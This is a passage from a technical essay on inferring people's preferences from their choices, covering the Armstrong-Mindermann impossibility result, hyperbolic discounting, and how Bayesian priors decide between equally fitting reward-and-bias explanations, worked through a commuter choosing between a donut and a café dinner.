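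Armstrong answered that the reasonable explanation has to contain more information than the policy, because it also implies how much the person loses through bias in every situation. For example, it implies that paying more after seeing a high number is a mistake and that paying more for better chocolate isn't. In the absurd explanations, these losses are trivial to specify, since they are either zero everywhere or the same at every step. So unless some simple rule computes the reasonable explanation's losses from the policy, a program that produces both the policy and those losses must be longer than one that produces only the policy. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute, since the shortest program for the policy might already contain the planner and the reward function. Armstrong agreed that this is possible, but took the failure to find a simple rule as evidence against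 it.

The conjecture remains open, though Armstrong's case seems more plausible for human judgments of bias, which depend on much besides behavior. The flipped explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. Kokotajlo thought the argument from it also proved too much, because anyone can add two canceling negations to a physical theory. But physicists want to predict what will happen, and both versions of the theory make the same predictions. Someone who wants to help the commuter has to choose between the original explanation and the flipped one, because they lead to opposite actions.

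Asking the commuter doesn't avoid the theorem either. Saying "I wish I'd had the dinner" is also behavior, so the observer needs a model of how the commuter's wants lead to statements.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behavior. The observer can't get these beliefs from observation alone. The theorem applies to both human observers and programs, yet people often agree about what someone wants and where that person is going wrong. People must therefore have such assumptions too.

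A candidate library is a set of normative assumptions written as formulas. The biased commuter values the dinner at 1.5 but acts at the shop door as if it were worth 0.5. By listing hyperbolic discounting as a bias type, the observer assumes that 1.5 is what the commuter really values and that the discount is a flaw in planning. But as Gabaix and Laibson describe, economists have for about a century mostly treated the discounting of later rewards as part of people's preferences. Under that view, the commuter cares less about later pleasures, and buying the donut is no mistake. No choice the commuter makes could show which description is right, because both predict the same choices.

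A finite library excludes the absurd planners that ignore the reward function entirely or try to minimize it. In the Boltzmann formula, reversing the sign of every reward and of β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the flipped commuter, who minimizes the reversed rewards, is a Boltzmann commuter with a negative β. The usual rule that β can't be negative rules out this commuter.

The commuter who wants to do exactly what they do is harder to rule out, because an odd reward function can explain the same behavior as an odd planner. Rawat and Rust point out that if the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, the economists' version of the Boltzmann model fits any behavior perfectly. With β = 1, a commuter who buys a donut on 73.1% of evenings would have a reward of −0.31 for the donut and −1.31 for the dinner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification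 and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise notes that any policy that gives each action a positive probability has a reward function of this kind that fits it, but this need not be the person's actual reward function.

If rewards were unrestricted, the observer could explain any behavior without a bias, so the library also has to limit the reward functions. In the commuter's case, we assumed that the values of the donut and the dinner don't change from evening to evening, and that the walk itself has no value.

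### An exact tie

Even with these limits, a rational commuter and a biased one can behave identically. If the donut is worth 1 and β = 2, a rational commuter with v = 0.5 and a biased commuter with v = 1.5 and k = 2 both buy a donut with probability 0.731, because both act as if the dinner were worth 0.5.

These two hypotheses assign the same probability to anything the commuter does at the shop door, so observing more evenings cannot favor one over the other. Yet they disagree about whether the commuter prefers the donut or the dinner. After 1,000 evenings with 731 donuts, the other two combinations of type and reward have almost no probability left, but the odds between the tied hypotheses still equal their prior odds.

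The tie isn't a result of choosing convenient numbers. Choices at the shop door depend on v and k only through v/(1 + k), the discounted value of the dinner. If the observer considers a continuous range of values for both, infinitely many combinations fit equally well:

| Discounting k | Value of the dinner v | Value at the shop door | Probability of a donut | What the commuter prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
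| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.731 | donut |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.731 | neither |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.731 | dinner |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.731 | dinner |

A false belief can explain the same behavior equally well. If the commuter doesn't discount but wrongly thinks the café is open only one evening in three, a dinner worth 1.5 again seems worth 0.5.

These hypotheses fit equally well only for choices made at the shop door. A choice made at another distance from the café could distinguish some of them, so what the observer can learn depends on the kind of data as well as the amount.

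In a problem with three situations and two actions, a policy consists of three independent probabilities. These are too few to determine the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, which by Rawat and Rust's count come to 22 numbers. Economists therefore add assumptions. They often take the discount factor as known, and they assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That assumption removes the false-belief type from the library before any data come in. Economists may also fix the reward of one action in each situation. If they fix it at the wrong value, the model can still fit the behavior perfectly, but the inferred rewards will be wrong and so may its predictions about a new environment.

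### Precision and the scale of rewards

The noise in a person's choices also trades off against the size of the rewards, because only the product of β and the rewards affects behavior. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't change this. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, lists this among the limits on what we can identify from behavior. It notes that two methods can find the same policy even though the reward and the noise mean different things in each.

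The scale of the rewards doesn't affect how one commuter ranks the donut and the dinner, but it matters when a program has to weigh one person's wants against another's. Suppose one rational commuter values the donut at 1 and the dinner at 0.5, with β = 2, and another values them at 10 and 5, with β = 0.2. Both buy a donut on 73.1% of evenings, so a program can't tell them apart from their choices. But if only one donut is left and one of them has to have the dinner, the first commuter would lose 0.5 and the second would lose 5.

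Setting the donut's reward to 1 does not remove the trade-off, because so far we have also set β to 2. If the observer doesn't know β, a donut frequency of 73.1% shows only that

β × (1 − v/(1 + k)) = 1.

For a biased commuter with k = 2, this gives v = 1.5 if β is 2, but v = 0.5 if β is 1.2. So an observer who knew how biased the commuter was would still need to know β to tell whether the commuter prefers the dinner.

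The trade-off does not seem to apply to some bias types. For example, the logarithmic form of loss aversion compresses large rewards more than small ones, so multiplying all rewards by 10 changes behavior in ways that a different β may not undo. In principle, the observer could then infer the scale from enough varied choices. But that inference depends entirely on assuming the curve is exactly logarithmic, and I would not expect a person's preferences for donuts to match a logarithm that closely.

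### When the observer already knows the bias

Skalse and Abate prove that for people who discount hyperbolically, even learning the bias type and its parameters is often not enough to determine their reward function from behavior, if that function can be anything.

Suppose the walk to the café can have value in itself, and the observer knows that the commuter discounts with k = 2 and that β is 2. A commuter who is indifferent to the walk and values the dinner at 1.5 acts as if going to the café were worth 1.5/3 = 0.5. So does a commuter who values the dinner at 0 and the walk at 0.5, which is not discounted because they enjoy it straight away. Both buy a donut on 73.1% of evenings, so the observer cannot tell them apart. Without discounting, though, going to the café would be worth 1.5 to the first commuter and 0.5 to the second, so the observer should encourage the first to walk on and the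 second to have the donut.

A rational commuter's behavior is also ambiguous, but the ambiguity is less harmful. A walk worth 0 and a dinner worth 1.5 produce the same behavior as a walk worth 1 and a dinner worth 0.5. Both total 1.5, so going to the café is the best choice either way. The observer would make a mistake only if the environment changed, for instance if a new bus took the commuter to the café without the walk. Rawat and Rust give the general rule that moving reward between an action and the situation it leads to, in the right proportion, leaves a rational person's policy unchanged under the present transition probabilities but not under others.

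The right proportion depends on the discounting, so a shift that leaves a hyperbolic discounter's behavior unchanged can alter what would be best for them. Skalse and Abate show that the problem is widespread, arising whenever three conditions hold: episodes always end, the person's choice of action affects the chance of reaching some later situation, and the person's discount for the first step of delay differs from the one the observer uses to judge what is best. Under these conditions, for any reward function, there is another that produces exactly the same behavior but has a different best policy. This holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute people.

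The theorem allows any reward function, so an observer who is sure that the walk is worth nothing can avoid the problem in this example. But the observer must get that certainty from something other than the commuter's choices at the shop door.

### Present bias in economics

Economists have studied the closely related question of whether choices can reveal how strongly people favor the present. They mostly use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simpler variant of the hyperbolic form. It applies ordinary exponential discounting, then reduces the value of every reward that isn't immediate by the same additional fraction.

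Whether behavior can separate reward from bias depends on what else the observer assumes. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies sophisticated people under exclusion restrictions, such as the assumption that two situations offer the same reward now but differ in what they lead to. The data then give polynomial equations for the two discount factors, which limits the number of possible solutions. The factors are usually identified, but hard to estimate precisely. Abbring and colleagues explain that exclusion restrictions don't capture preference reversals well, even though reversals are the defining feature of present bias.

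Assuming sophistication also rules out partial naivety, which choices may not reveal. A partly naive person knows that they will be tempted later but underestimates how much. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) assumes full sophistication because the degree of naivety would otherwise not be identified. The degree of naivety depends on what people expect themselves to do, but the observer sees only what they actually do.

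Another approach looks at when people finish a task with a deadline. Someone who leaves it late may be procrastinating, or may be waiting for a day when the task is less unpleasant. The observer doesn't see how the payoff from doing the task varies from day to day. According to *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), economically sensible restrictions on this variation would not be enough to identify present bias. That would take further assumptions about the finer shape of the payoff distribution, and these usually have no convincing economic justification.

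### Types that imitate one another

Some ties are between explanations that have very little in common psychologically. One example is the apparent discounting that Gabaix and Laibson trace to noisy forecasts by patient people. When such a person imagines a reward of true value u at delay t, they get an estimate s, which equals u plus random noise. The variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, as σ_ε² × t. The person also knows that rewards of this sort vary around an average μ with variance σ_u². Adjusting the estimate towards this average gives the forecast

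μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

If μ is 0, the average forecast is u/(1 + αt). This is the hyperbolic discounting formula with α in place of k, even though the person doesn't discount.

With α = 2, a patient commuter whose enjoyment of the dinner would be 1.5 forecasts 0.5 on average at the shop door. If σ_u is about 1.72 and the commuter makes a new forecast each evening, the forecast errors lead the commuter to choose a donut on 73.1% of evenings, even without Boltzmann noise. This is therefore another hypothesis that predicts the same behavior.

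These forecasters can also reverse their preferences, as hyperbolic discounters do. A forecaster may reserve a table at the café and then buy a donut, because forecasts about the nearer reward become more precise first. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter might pay to avoid the donut shop. The forecasters in Gabaix and Laibson would not, because they have no self-control problem and expect their later judgments to be better informed. In this respect they behave like naive hyperbolic discounters.

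The match isn't perfect in every setting. If the commuter expects a typical dinner to be worth 1 instead of 0, the average forecast is 1 + 0.5/3 ≈ 1.17, and the commuter will choose the dinner more often than not. Forecasts should also improve with experience, so the imitation is more convincing for unfamiliar choices than for a café the commuter has visited a hundred times. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys doing an abstract computer task acted as if rewards lost 10% of their value per second, but showed very little discounting when the task resembled foraging.

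Imitation can also affect how people appear to learn. In a common experiment, participants choose repeatedly between two options, each of which pays 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. Psychologists often model their learning with a simple rule called Q-learning, in which the estimated value Q of an option moves some way towards each new result r:

new Q = Q + learning rate × (r − Q)

The model usually has separate learning rates for results that are better and worse than expected. Psychologists call it positivity bias when people learn more from good news than bad news about the option they chose. They call it confirmation bias when people also learn more from bad news than good news about the option they passed up. Researchers have reported such biases in adults, adolescents, rodents and macaques.

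Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, applied this method to simulated learners that had neither positivity bias nor confirmation bias. They updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which in this task amounts to Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/(t + 3) after t results, for good and bad results alike. The rate falls from 1/3 at the start to 1/24 after 21 results, because each new result matters less as evidence accumulates. When Godara fitted the usual model, whose learning rates stay constant, the fit still showed both biases.

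Bayesian learners switch between the options less often than a model with a constant, unbiased learning rate would predict, because their estimates of the options' values barely move after the first few results. Confirmation bias also reduces switching, by driving the two estimates apart. A model that can't lower its learning rate over time can therefore match the low rate of switching only by adding a bias.

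Godara also compared the models on data from an earlier experiment with human participants. The full Q-learning model, with five free parameters, fitted the choices best. After a standard penalty for extra parameters, the Bayesian model, which has only one, was the best model for the largest number of participants. Its average score (lower is better) was 22.1, against 23.3 for a simpler confirmation-bias model and 28.2 for the full model. Scores varied by more than 10 points between participants, so the 1.2-point gap between the Bayesian and confirmation-bias models is small. Godara doesn't conclude that people are Bayesian, and suggests that a mixture of falling learning rates and some real bias may describe them better.

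## How far the answer depends on the prior

Bayes' rule gives an answer even when several explanations fit the behavior equally well, provided the prior is a proper probability distribution. But in such cases the model will contain some quantity that the data give no information about, and its probabilities will be the same after the data as before. Poirier (1998) makes this point in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, saying that there is no "Bayesian free lunch".

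### What more evenings can change

To find the part of the prior that the data leave unchanged, we can split the unknowns in two. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, writes φ for everything that affects the probability of the data and λ for the rest. For choices at the shop door, φ is the long-run share of evenings on which the commuter buys a donut, and λ is whatever else we need to work out the rewards, such as the bias type.

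For a given φ, every λ gives the choices the same probability. That probability therefore cancels when we apply Bayes' rule, leaving

P(λ | φ, choices) = P(λ | φ).

The joint posterior is P(φ | choices) × P(λ | φ). Observing more evenings narrows the first factor, but the second comes from the prior and never changes. Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, credits Moon and Schorfheide with a rigorous proof in 2012 of this limiting behavior as the data grow.

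This is why the commuter's tied hypotheses, rational with v = 0.5 and biased with v = 1.5, keep their prior odds at a true donut rate of 0.731. If the observer starts with a probability of 0.8 for the biased type and splits each type's probability equally between the two values of v, the biased hypothesis ends at 0.8 and the rational one at 0.2. At a true rate of 0.841, the data would identify the type, because only a biased commuter with v = 0.5 buys donuts that often.

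Data can still change the overall probability of λ, even though they cannot change its probability given φ. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, explain that this happens when the prior links λ and φ. For example, suppose k and v have independent uniform priors, with k between 0 and 5 and v between 0 and 3. The prior probability that k is above 1 is 0.80. An observer who sees a donut rate of 0.731 learns only that v/(1 + k) = 0.5, but this raises the probability that k is above 1 to 0.91.

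This happens because a larger k maps the same range of v to a smaller range of shop-door values. With k = 4, dinners worth 0 to 3 seem worth 0 to 0.6, so the prior density at 0.5 is five times what it is with k = 0. The posterior for k is therefore proportional to 1 + k. If the observer had instead given each doubling of v the same probability, over a range from 0.1 to 10, the density at 0.5 would be the same for every k in the range, and the probability would have stayed at 0.80. Both priors on v look harmless, and the observer could not learn which to use from any choice at the shop door.

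### The limit for the weights of bias types

The same reasoning applies to the weights of whole bias types. Write L(φ) for the likelihood and π_j(φ) for the prior density under type j. Then

marginal likelihood of type j = ∫ L(φ) × π_j(φ) dφ

With many evenings, L(φ) becomes a narrow spike at the true value φ†. The prior density hardly varies across the spike, so the integral is approximately π_j(φ†) times the area under the spike. That area is the same for both types and cancels from their ratio. Gustafson's limit follows:

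limiting odds of two types = prior odds × π₁(φ†) / π₂(φ†)

If only one of the two types can produce φ†, that type ends up with all the probability. If both can, the odds between them settle at a finite number.

For the commuter, we can use the shop-door value of the dinner, v/(1 + k), as φ. With β fixed at 2, this value and the donut rate determine each other, so the density ratio is the same whichever we use. Suppose v is uniform on 0 to 3 under both types. For a rational commuter, the shop-door value is v, so its density is 1/3. For a biased commuter, it is v/3, which is uniform on 0 to 1 and has density 1. At the true value of 0.5, the ratio is 3 to 1 in favor of the biased type.

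The limit doesn't take long to reach. After the ten evenings with seven donuts, the ratio of marginal likelihoods is already 2.7.

If v is instead uniform on 0 to 9 for the biased type and still uniform on 0 to 3 for the rational type, the shop-door value is uniform on 0 to 3 under both, and the ratio is 1 to 1. The types have equal marginal likelihoods for any set of choices, however small. Tripling the range of v under the biased type has the same effect as lowering its prior odds from 1:1 to 1:3. The table gives the limit for these and some other priors, always with even prior odds between the types and a true donut rate of 0.731.

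| Prior on the dinner's value v | Limiting odds for the biased type | Probability that the commuter prefers the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 3 for both types | 3 | 0.75 |
| Uniform on 0 to 3 if rational, 0 to 9 if biased | 1 | 0.50 |
| Uniform on 0 to 9 if rational, 0 to 3 if biased | 9 | 0.90 |
| Exponential with mean 1 for both types | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| Same probability for each doubling, 0.1 to 10, for both types | 1 | 0.50 |

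The prior on rewards within each type matters as much as the prior over types. It gets less attention because giving each type probability one half already seems fully neutral.

The factor of 3 follows from a more general rule. In *Uncertain identification*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2022) consider models that start from the same prior on φ, with each model excluding the values it cannot produce. In the limit, a model that fits gains weight in inverse proportion to the prior probability of the values it allows. A biased commuter with v of at most 3 can produce only a third of the shop-door values that a rational one can, so it gains a factor of 3. Giacomini and colleagues compare this to Ockham's razor, since the more restrictive of two models that fit gains more weight. They also prove that if the models allow the same values of φ and share a prior on it, no data will change the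 weights.

The 3 to 1 is real evidence only if the observer had a good reason for choosing the range. If the observer has good reason to think that no dinner could be worth more than three donuts, then a biased commuter has to buy donuts on at least half of all evenings, while a rational one might not, so seeing mostly donuts is evidence of bias. But if the observer chose 3 only because it is a convenient round number, the 3 to 1 is just as arbitrary. The range also affects whether the data could refute the biased type. Seeing a commuter mostly choose the dinner would rule that type out if v could be at most 3, but not if v could be as high as 9.

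### When an assumption may be true

Gustafson's own example comes from a survey of HIV infection. Of 787 blood samples, 699 tested negative, 52 positive and 36 had no result. One model allows infected people to be more or less likely than others to have a missing result, so the infection rate remains uncertain however large the survey is. A second model assumes that results go missing at random, which would make the people with results representative. Nobody can test this assumption from the survey, because the missing results are unknown.

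Even so, the marginal likelihood of the second model is 3.73 times that of the first. With even prior odds, the untestable assumption has a posterior probability of 0.789.

The limit formula explains this. The first model has a uniform prior over the probabilities of the four combinations of infected or not and missing or not, which gives the missing share m a density of 6m(1 − m), highest at one half. The second model has a uniform prior on m, with density 1. The limiting ratio is therefore 1/(6m(1 − m)), or about 3.8 at the observed share of 4.6%. The assumption gains support because few results are missing, but that isn't evidence about why they are missing. The limiting ratio can't fall below 2/3, its value when half the results are missing. So if the assumption starts at even odds, no survey of this kind, however large, could lower its probability much below 0.40.

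Including such an assumption can still be reasonable. Gustafson compared an investigator who allows that results may go missing at random with one who never assumes it, supposing unlimited data and averaging over many possible truths. When the assumption held in half of the cases, the first investigator's typical error in the infection rate was 16% lower than the second's (0.136 against 0.162). When it never held, the first investigator's error was 12% higher (0.177 against 0.158).

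The prior's effect on the answer varies by problem. In one example, a tentative assumption about the relative size of two groups lowered the error by 3.5% when it was appropriate and raised it by 1.9% when it was not. In another, where the assumption was that health records contain no classification errors, the figures were 25% and 45%.

Adding a rational type to the commuter's library involves the same trade-off. Suppose the priors keep the two types at even odds, and let u be the dinner's shop-door value. An observer who assumes that everyone is biased estimates v as 3u, while one who allows for both types estimates it as 2u, the average of u and 3u. If half of all commuters are rational, the first observer is off by 2u half the time and right otherwise, while the second is always off by u. The second observer's root-mean-square error is then 29% lower than the first's. If all commuters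 are biased, the first observer makes no error and the second is still off by u. A type is therefore worth including only if there is a reasonable chance that some people are of that type.

### Reporting the dependence

The simplest check is to repeat the calculation for several priors over types. With v uniform on 0 to 3 under both types, prior probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 for the biased type give limits of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96. It can be more useful to work backwards from a conclusion to the prior it requires, so that readers can judge whether they find bias that probable. To be at least 90% sure that the commuter prefers the dinner, an observer must start with a probability of at least 0.75 for the biased type. With the wider range of 0 to 9 for that type, the observer must start with at least 0.90.

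Such a sweep still depends on the chosen reward priors. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) go further in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, which builds on a 2012 paper by Kitagawa. They keep a single prior for φ, which the data can correct, and allow every prior for the rest given φ. This produces a class of posteriors, which they summarize by the lowest and highest probability any of them gives a claim.

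We can find these bounds without trying every prior. For each φ, the identified set contains all the values of the unknown that fit equally well. If any of these values makes the claim false, the least favorable prior puts all its probability on such a value. The lower probability is therefore the posterior probability that the claim is true for every value in the identified set. Similarly, the upper probability is the posterior probability that it is true for at least one value in the set.

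Suppose k can be anything from 0 to 5, the dinner can have any value v, and all donut rates from 0 to 1 are equally probable beforehand. If the dinner seems worth a positive amount u at the shop door, then v can be anything from u to 6u. The commuter prefers the dinner if v is above 1, which is true for every v in that range if u is above 1, and for some v in the range if u is above 1/6. After seven donuts in ten evenings, the lower probability that the commuter prefers the dinner is 0.11 and the upper probability is 0.92.

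More data widen this gap. As the observer becomes sure that the donut rate is 0.731, the identified set for v settles at 0.5 to 3, which includes values on both sides of 1, so the bounds go to 0 and 1. Early on, the observer can't rule out donut rates at which every k would lead to the same answer, which keeps the bounds away from 0 and 1.

Other conclusions hold under every prior in the class. At a donut rate of 0.731, the dinner is worth at least half as much as the donut, whatever k is. If the commuter bought donuts on only 40% of evenings, the dinner would have to be worth at least 1.2 times as much as the donut, so the commuter would prefer the dinner under every prior. This conclusion depends on the library containing only biases against the dinner, and it might not hold if the commuter could also overrate the café.

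A narrow interval from a single prior can hide all of this. With the uniform priors on k and v from earlier, and unlimited evenings at a rate of 0.731, the shortest interval with 90% posterior probability for v runs from 1.06 to 3. It excludes every value at which the commuter would prefer the donut, even though values down to 0.5 fit the behavior exactly as well. To measure how much a chosen prior contributes, Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest comparing the width of such an interval with that of one that has at least 90% probability under every prior in the class. Here the second interval is the whole identified set, which has a width of 2.5. The first has a width of 1.94, so the choice of prior shortens the interval by 22%.

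*Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that in some economic applications, this comparison has shown that much of the apparent information in a standard posterior came from the part of the prior that data can't revise. For models of people who plan ahead, *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) recommends reporting identified sets because in the limit they don't depend on the shape of the prior, although these sets may be wider than necessary.

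The computation can also be manageable. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) describes drawing choice probabilities from their posterior, then finding the identified set for each draw. The draws are independent, which lets many computers share the work. In a library with long planning problems, each set would still require a search over rewards and biases, which could take a lot of computation.

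### Between one prior and all of them

Bounds of 0 and 1 are accurate but give little help to someone who has to decide what to do. The upper bound here comes from a prior that assigns probability 1 to the commuter having the steepest possible discounting, and few people would take that prior seriously. Giacomini and colleagues offer a compromise in which the observer puts a definite probability on each model but leaves the prior open within the models that don't identify the answer.

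They used this to examine whether US output falls after the central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates. A model in which neither output nor prices react within the same quarter implies that it does. A second model drops the assumption about prices and leaves open whether output rises or falls. No data can distinguish the two models, so their weights stay at the values the researcher chose. To conclude that output falls on average under every prior in the second model, the researcher has to give the first model a prior probability above 0.28. If the second model instead restricts only the directions in which prices and interest rates move, the required probability is 0.83.

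In the commuter's version, v is 0.5 for the rational type and between 0.5 and 3 for the biased type, whose k can be anywhere from 0 to 5. Assume both types have the same prior on shop-door values, so their weights never change. If the rational type has probability w, the average of v can be as high as 0.5w + 3(1 − w). The observer can conclude that the average is below the donut's value of 1, whatever the prior on k, only if w is above 0.8.

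*Estimation Under Ambiguity* takes another intermediate approach, starting from a benchmark prior and finding bounds over all priors close to it. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) gives a general framework for sets of priors that includes the every-prior approach as a special case. For the commuter, an observer might accept any probability from 0.35 to 0.65 for the biased type and any density ratio from 1 to 3. The probability that the commuter prefers the dinner then lies between 0.35 and 0.85. This range includes 0.5, so whether the commuter more likely prefers the dinner depends on the prior, but no prior in the set makes either conclusion nearly certain.

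### Testing the prior when the reward is known

Simulated people allow a different kind of check, because the experimenter knows their rewards and can see which parts of the prior make the estimates worse. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, did this for altruism, which raises a similar problem to bias. Someone who helps a colleague cook may enjoy cooking or may care about the colleague. In their model, a person's effective reward is

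own reward + λ × average of the other people's own rewards,

where λ is the person's altruism (not Gustafson's λ). It is 0 for an egoist and negative for someone who likes to see others do badly. The observer has to infer both λ and each person's own reward function from the same behavior.

Villin and Dimitrakakis put a normal prior centered on 0 on the reward parameters, a uniform prior from −5 to 5 on altruism, and an exponential prior on the precision β. They varied some of these priors in random games with three players, 343 situations and five actions, and averaged the results over five runs.

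Changing the prior on β from uniform to sharply peaked made little difference to two of the inference methods. The width of the reward prior mattered far more. Both methods struggled to recover rewards and altruism when that prior was very narrow or very wide, and when it was almost uniform, the reward estimates were no better than random guesses. Altruism estimates were also more sensitive to the choice of prior than reward estimates.

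This is more evidence that a nearly flat reward prior isn't a safe default, although the reason may be partly computational. Villin and Dimitrakakis's program passes each reward parameter through an S-shaped curve that keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A uniform prior on the parameter from −9 to 9, the limits they use, would put about three quarters of its probability on rewards within 0.1 of 0 or 1. The true rewards in their random games are all 0 or 1, so such a prior should suit them fairly well. But the curve is almost flat at both ends, so it gives little guidance there to a sampler that follows slopes. Villin and Dimitrakakis also link strong normal priors to fast convergence of the sampler. Their test therefore can't show how much of the failure would remain with an exact calculation.

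The observer in these tests also saw the same people in several groups, which in theory can identify altruism exactly, but the reward prior still mattered. An observer with limited data can depend heavily on the prior even for quantities that unlimited data would reveal.

### Where a prior could come from

If the answer depends on the prior, the prior needs a better justification than convenience. One source is studies of how common different biases are. If most people in a population discount steeply, an observer has reason to start with a high probability that a new member does too. Villin and Dimitrakakis likewise suggest that, when empirical data are available, one could replace their uniform prior on altruism with, for example, one centered on egoism.

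Studies of bias already assume something about rewards. Suppose every commuter in a town buys a donut on 73.1% of evenings. Because biased and unbiased models explain this behavior equally well, the share of biased commuters could be anything from 0 to 100%, and surveying more commuters at the shop door would not narrow the range. A population model can learn the share only if something else constrains the rewards.

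Studies of discounting often use money for this purpose because the experimenter knows the amounts, but the reward is the value the person places on the money. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $150 one time step later. If value is proportional to money, k is 0.5. If value grows with the square root of money, the later payment is worth only 1.22 times the earlier one, and k is 0.22. The same choice therefore gives different estimates of the bias, depending on how the person is assumed to value money.

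Earlier studies also leave parts of a prior unspecified, and someone has to choose them. Giacomini and colleagues discuss a prior that the economists Baumeister and Hamilton based on a meta-analysis. Baumeister and Hamilton used the evidence to set the averages and the spread, and chose the rest of the prior's shape for convenience. It is especially hard to find out how the unknowns depend on each other, and Giacomini and colleagues warn that not knowing this is different from knowing that they are independent.

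That gap matters here because the part of the prior that survives is the relation between type and reward. Suppose reliable studies found that 60% of commuters are biased and that half of all commuters value the dinner at 1.5 and the other half at 0.5. If type and reward are independent, a commuter with a donut rate of 0.731 is biased, and so prefers the dinner, with probability 0.60. If instead only a quarter of biased commuters value the dinner at 1.5, seven eighths of rational commuters must do so to keep the overall share at one half. Very few rational commuters then have v = 0.5, so the probability rises to 0.75. The same two percentages are consistent with any probability from 0.56 to 1, depending on how type and reward are related.

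A bias measured in one setting may also not carry over to another, as in the monkey experiment that Gabaix and Laibson cite. For example, a person's k for money may predict their k for donuts poorly.

Experiments in which researchers assign the rewards, such as the one by Ghosal and colleagues, are less circular and could probably supply reasonable priors for noise and short planning horizons, though not for temptation. Treating discounting as a mistake is a normative assumption, whatever such studies find.

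A rough prior may be good enough. The commuter with a donut rate of 0.731 prefers the dinner only if k is above 1. If studies of money put k at 0.22 or 0.5, depending on how people value money, and the same k applied to food, the dinner would be worth 0.61 or 0.75 respectively. Both values of k are below 1, so the observer could conclude that the commuter prefers the donut without settling how people value money.

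## Evidence that can separate reward from bias

An observer who sees only choices at the shop door has to rely on the prior to distinguish a rational commuter who values the dinner at 0.5 from a biased one who values it at 1.5. Other kinds of observation can also separate the two, but each helps only if the observer assumes that something stays the same between the old observations and the new ones, so the impossibility theorem still applies.

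### Removing the delay

Suppose the café sends someone to the station exit with boxed dinners, so the commuter can have either a donut or a dinner immediately. The rational commuter still compares 1 with 0.5 and, at β = 2, takes the donut with probability 0.731. The biased commuter now has nothing to discount, so they compare 1 with 1.5 and take the donut with probability 0.269. Each donut choice multiplies the odds in favor of the rational hypothesis by 0.731/0.269 = e, about 2.7, and each dinner choice divides them by e.

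Over ten such offers, a biased commuter chooses dinner 7.31 times and a donut 2.69 times on average. These choices shift the log odds towards the biased hypothesis by 4.6 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which multiplies the odds by about 100. The average shift per offer, 0.46 nats, is the KL divergence between the two predictions, which measures how much worse the wrong hypothesis predicts the choices than the right one. Ten choices can still mislead, since a biased commuter would choose six or more donuts about 3% of the time.

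The boxed dinner shows what the commuter prefers but not which bias they have. A commuter who doesn't discount but wrongly thinks the café is open only one evening in three would also take the donut with probability 0.269, because whether the café is open no longer matters.

The test also fails if the reward itself depends on the delay. A rational commuter might value a dinner at 1.5 if they can eat it at once but at 0.5 if they have to wait, perhaps because they don't enjoy eating late. This commuter takes the donut with probability 0.731 at the shop door and 0.269 when both options are immediate, just like the biased commuter. Testing more delays wouldn't help, because the observer could give the dinner a different reward at each delay. The 100 to 1 figure therefore depends on assuming that the same reward function applies in both settings.

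Abbring and colleagues make the same point about preference reversals, which changing tastes can explain as well as present bias can. Changing tastes seem to be common. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, ran experiments designed to separate them from present bias. About half of the subjects who made inconsistent choices over time had stationary preferences, meaning that delaying both rewards by the same amount didn't change which one they preferred. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that it sometimes would, so these people's changes of mind probably had another cause.

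The observer also has to be right about the delays. With k = 2, a ten-minute queue at the donut shop halves the donut's value, so the biased commuter would buy one on 50 evenings in 100 instead of 73. An observer who overlooked the queue would underestimate the bias. *How Soon Is Now?* suggests that a similar delay may explain why several recent studies found little present bias for money. The experimenters had slightly delayed the supposedly immediate payment to make early and late payments equally convenient.

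### Changing the risk and measuring beliefs

Changing the odds can also separate risk aversion from a low reward. Suppose the café really is closed one evening in four, and the commuter knows it. A risk-neutral commuter who values the dinner at 0.67 acts as if walking on were worth 0.5. So does a risk-averse commuter who values it at 1.5 but considers only the worst 37.5% of evenings. If the café now guarantees that it will be open, the first commuter buys a donut on 66 evenings in 100 and the second on 27. This test assumes that the commuter believes the guarantee and keeps the same attitude to risk.

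To separate false beliefs from discounting, the observer could put up a sign at the station saying the café is open. If the commuter's only problem was the false belief, the probability of a donut falls to 0.269. A discounter who already knew the café was open would behave as before.

The observer could also ask the commuter how often they think the café is open. This replaces the assumption of rational expectations, which Abbring and colleagues rely on, with the weaker assumption that the commuter acts on the belief they state.

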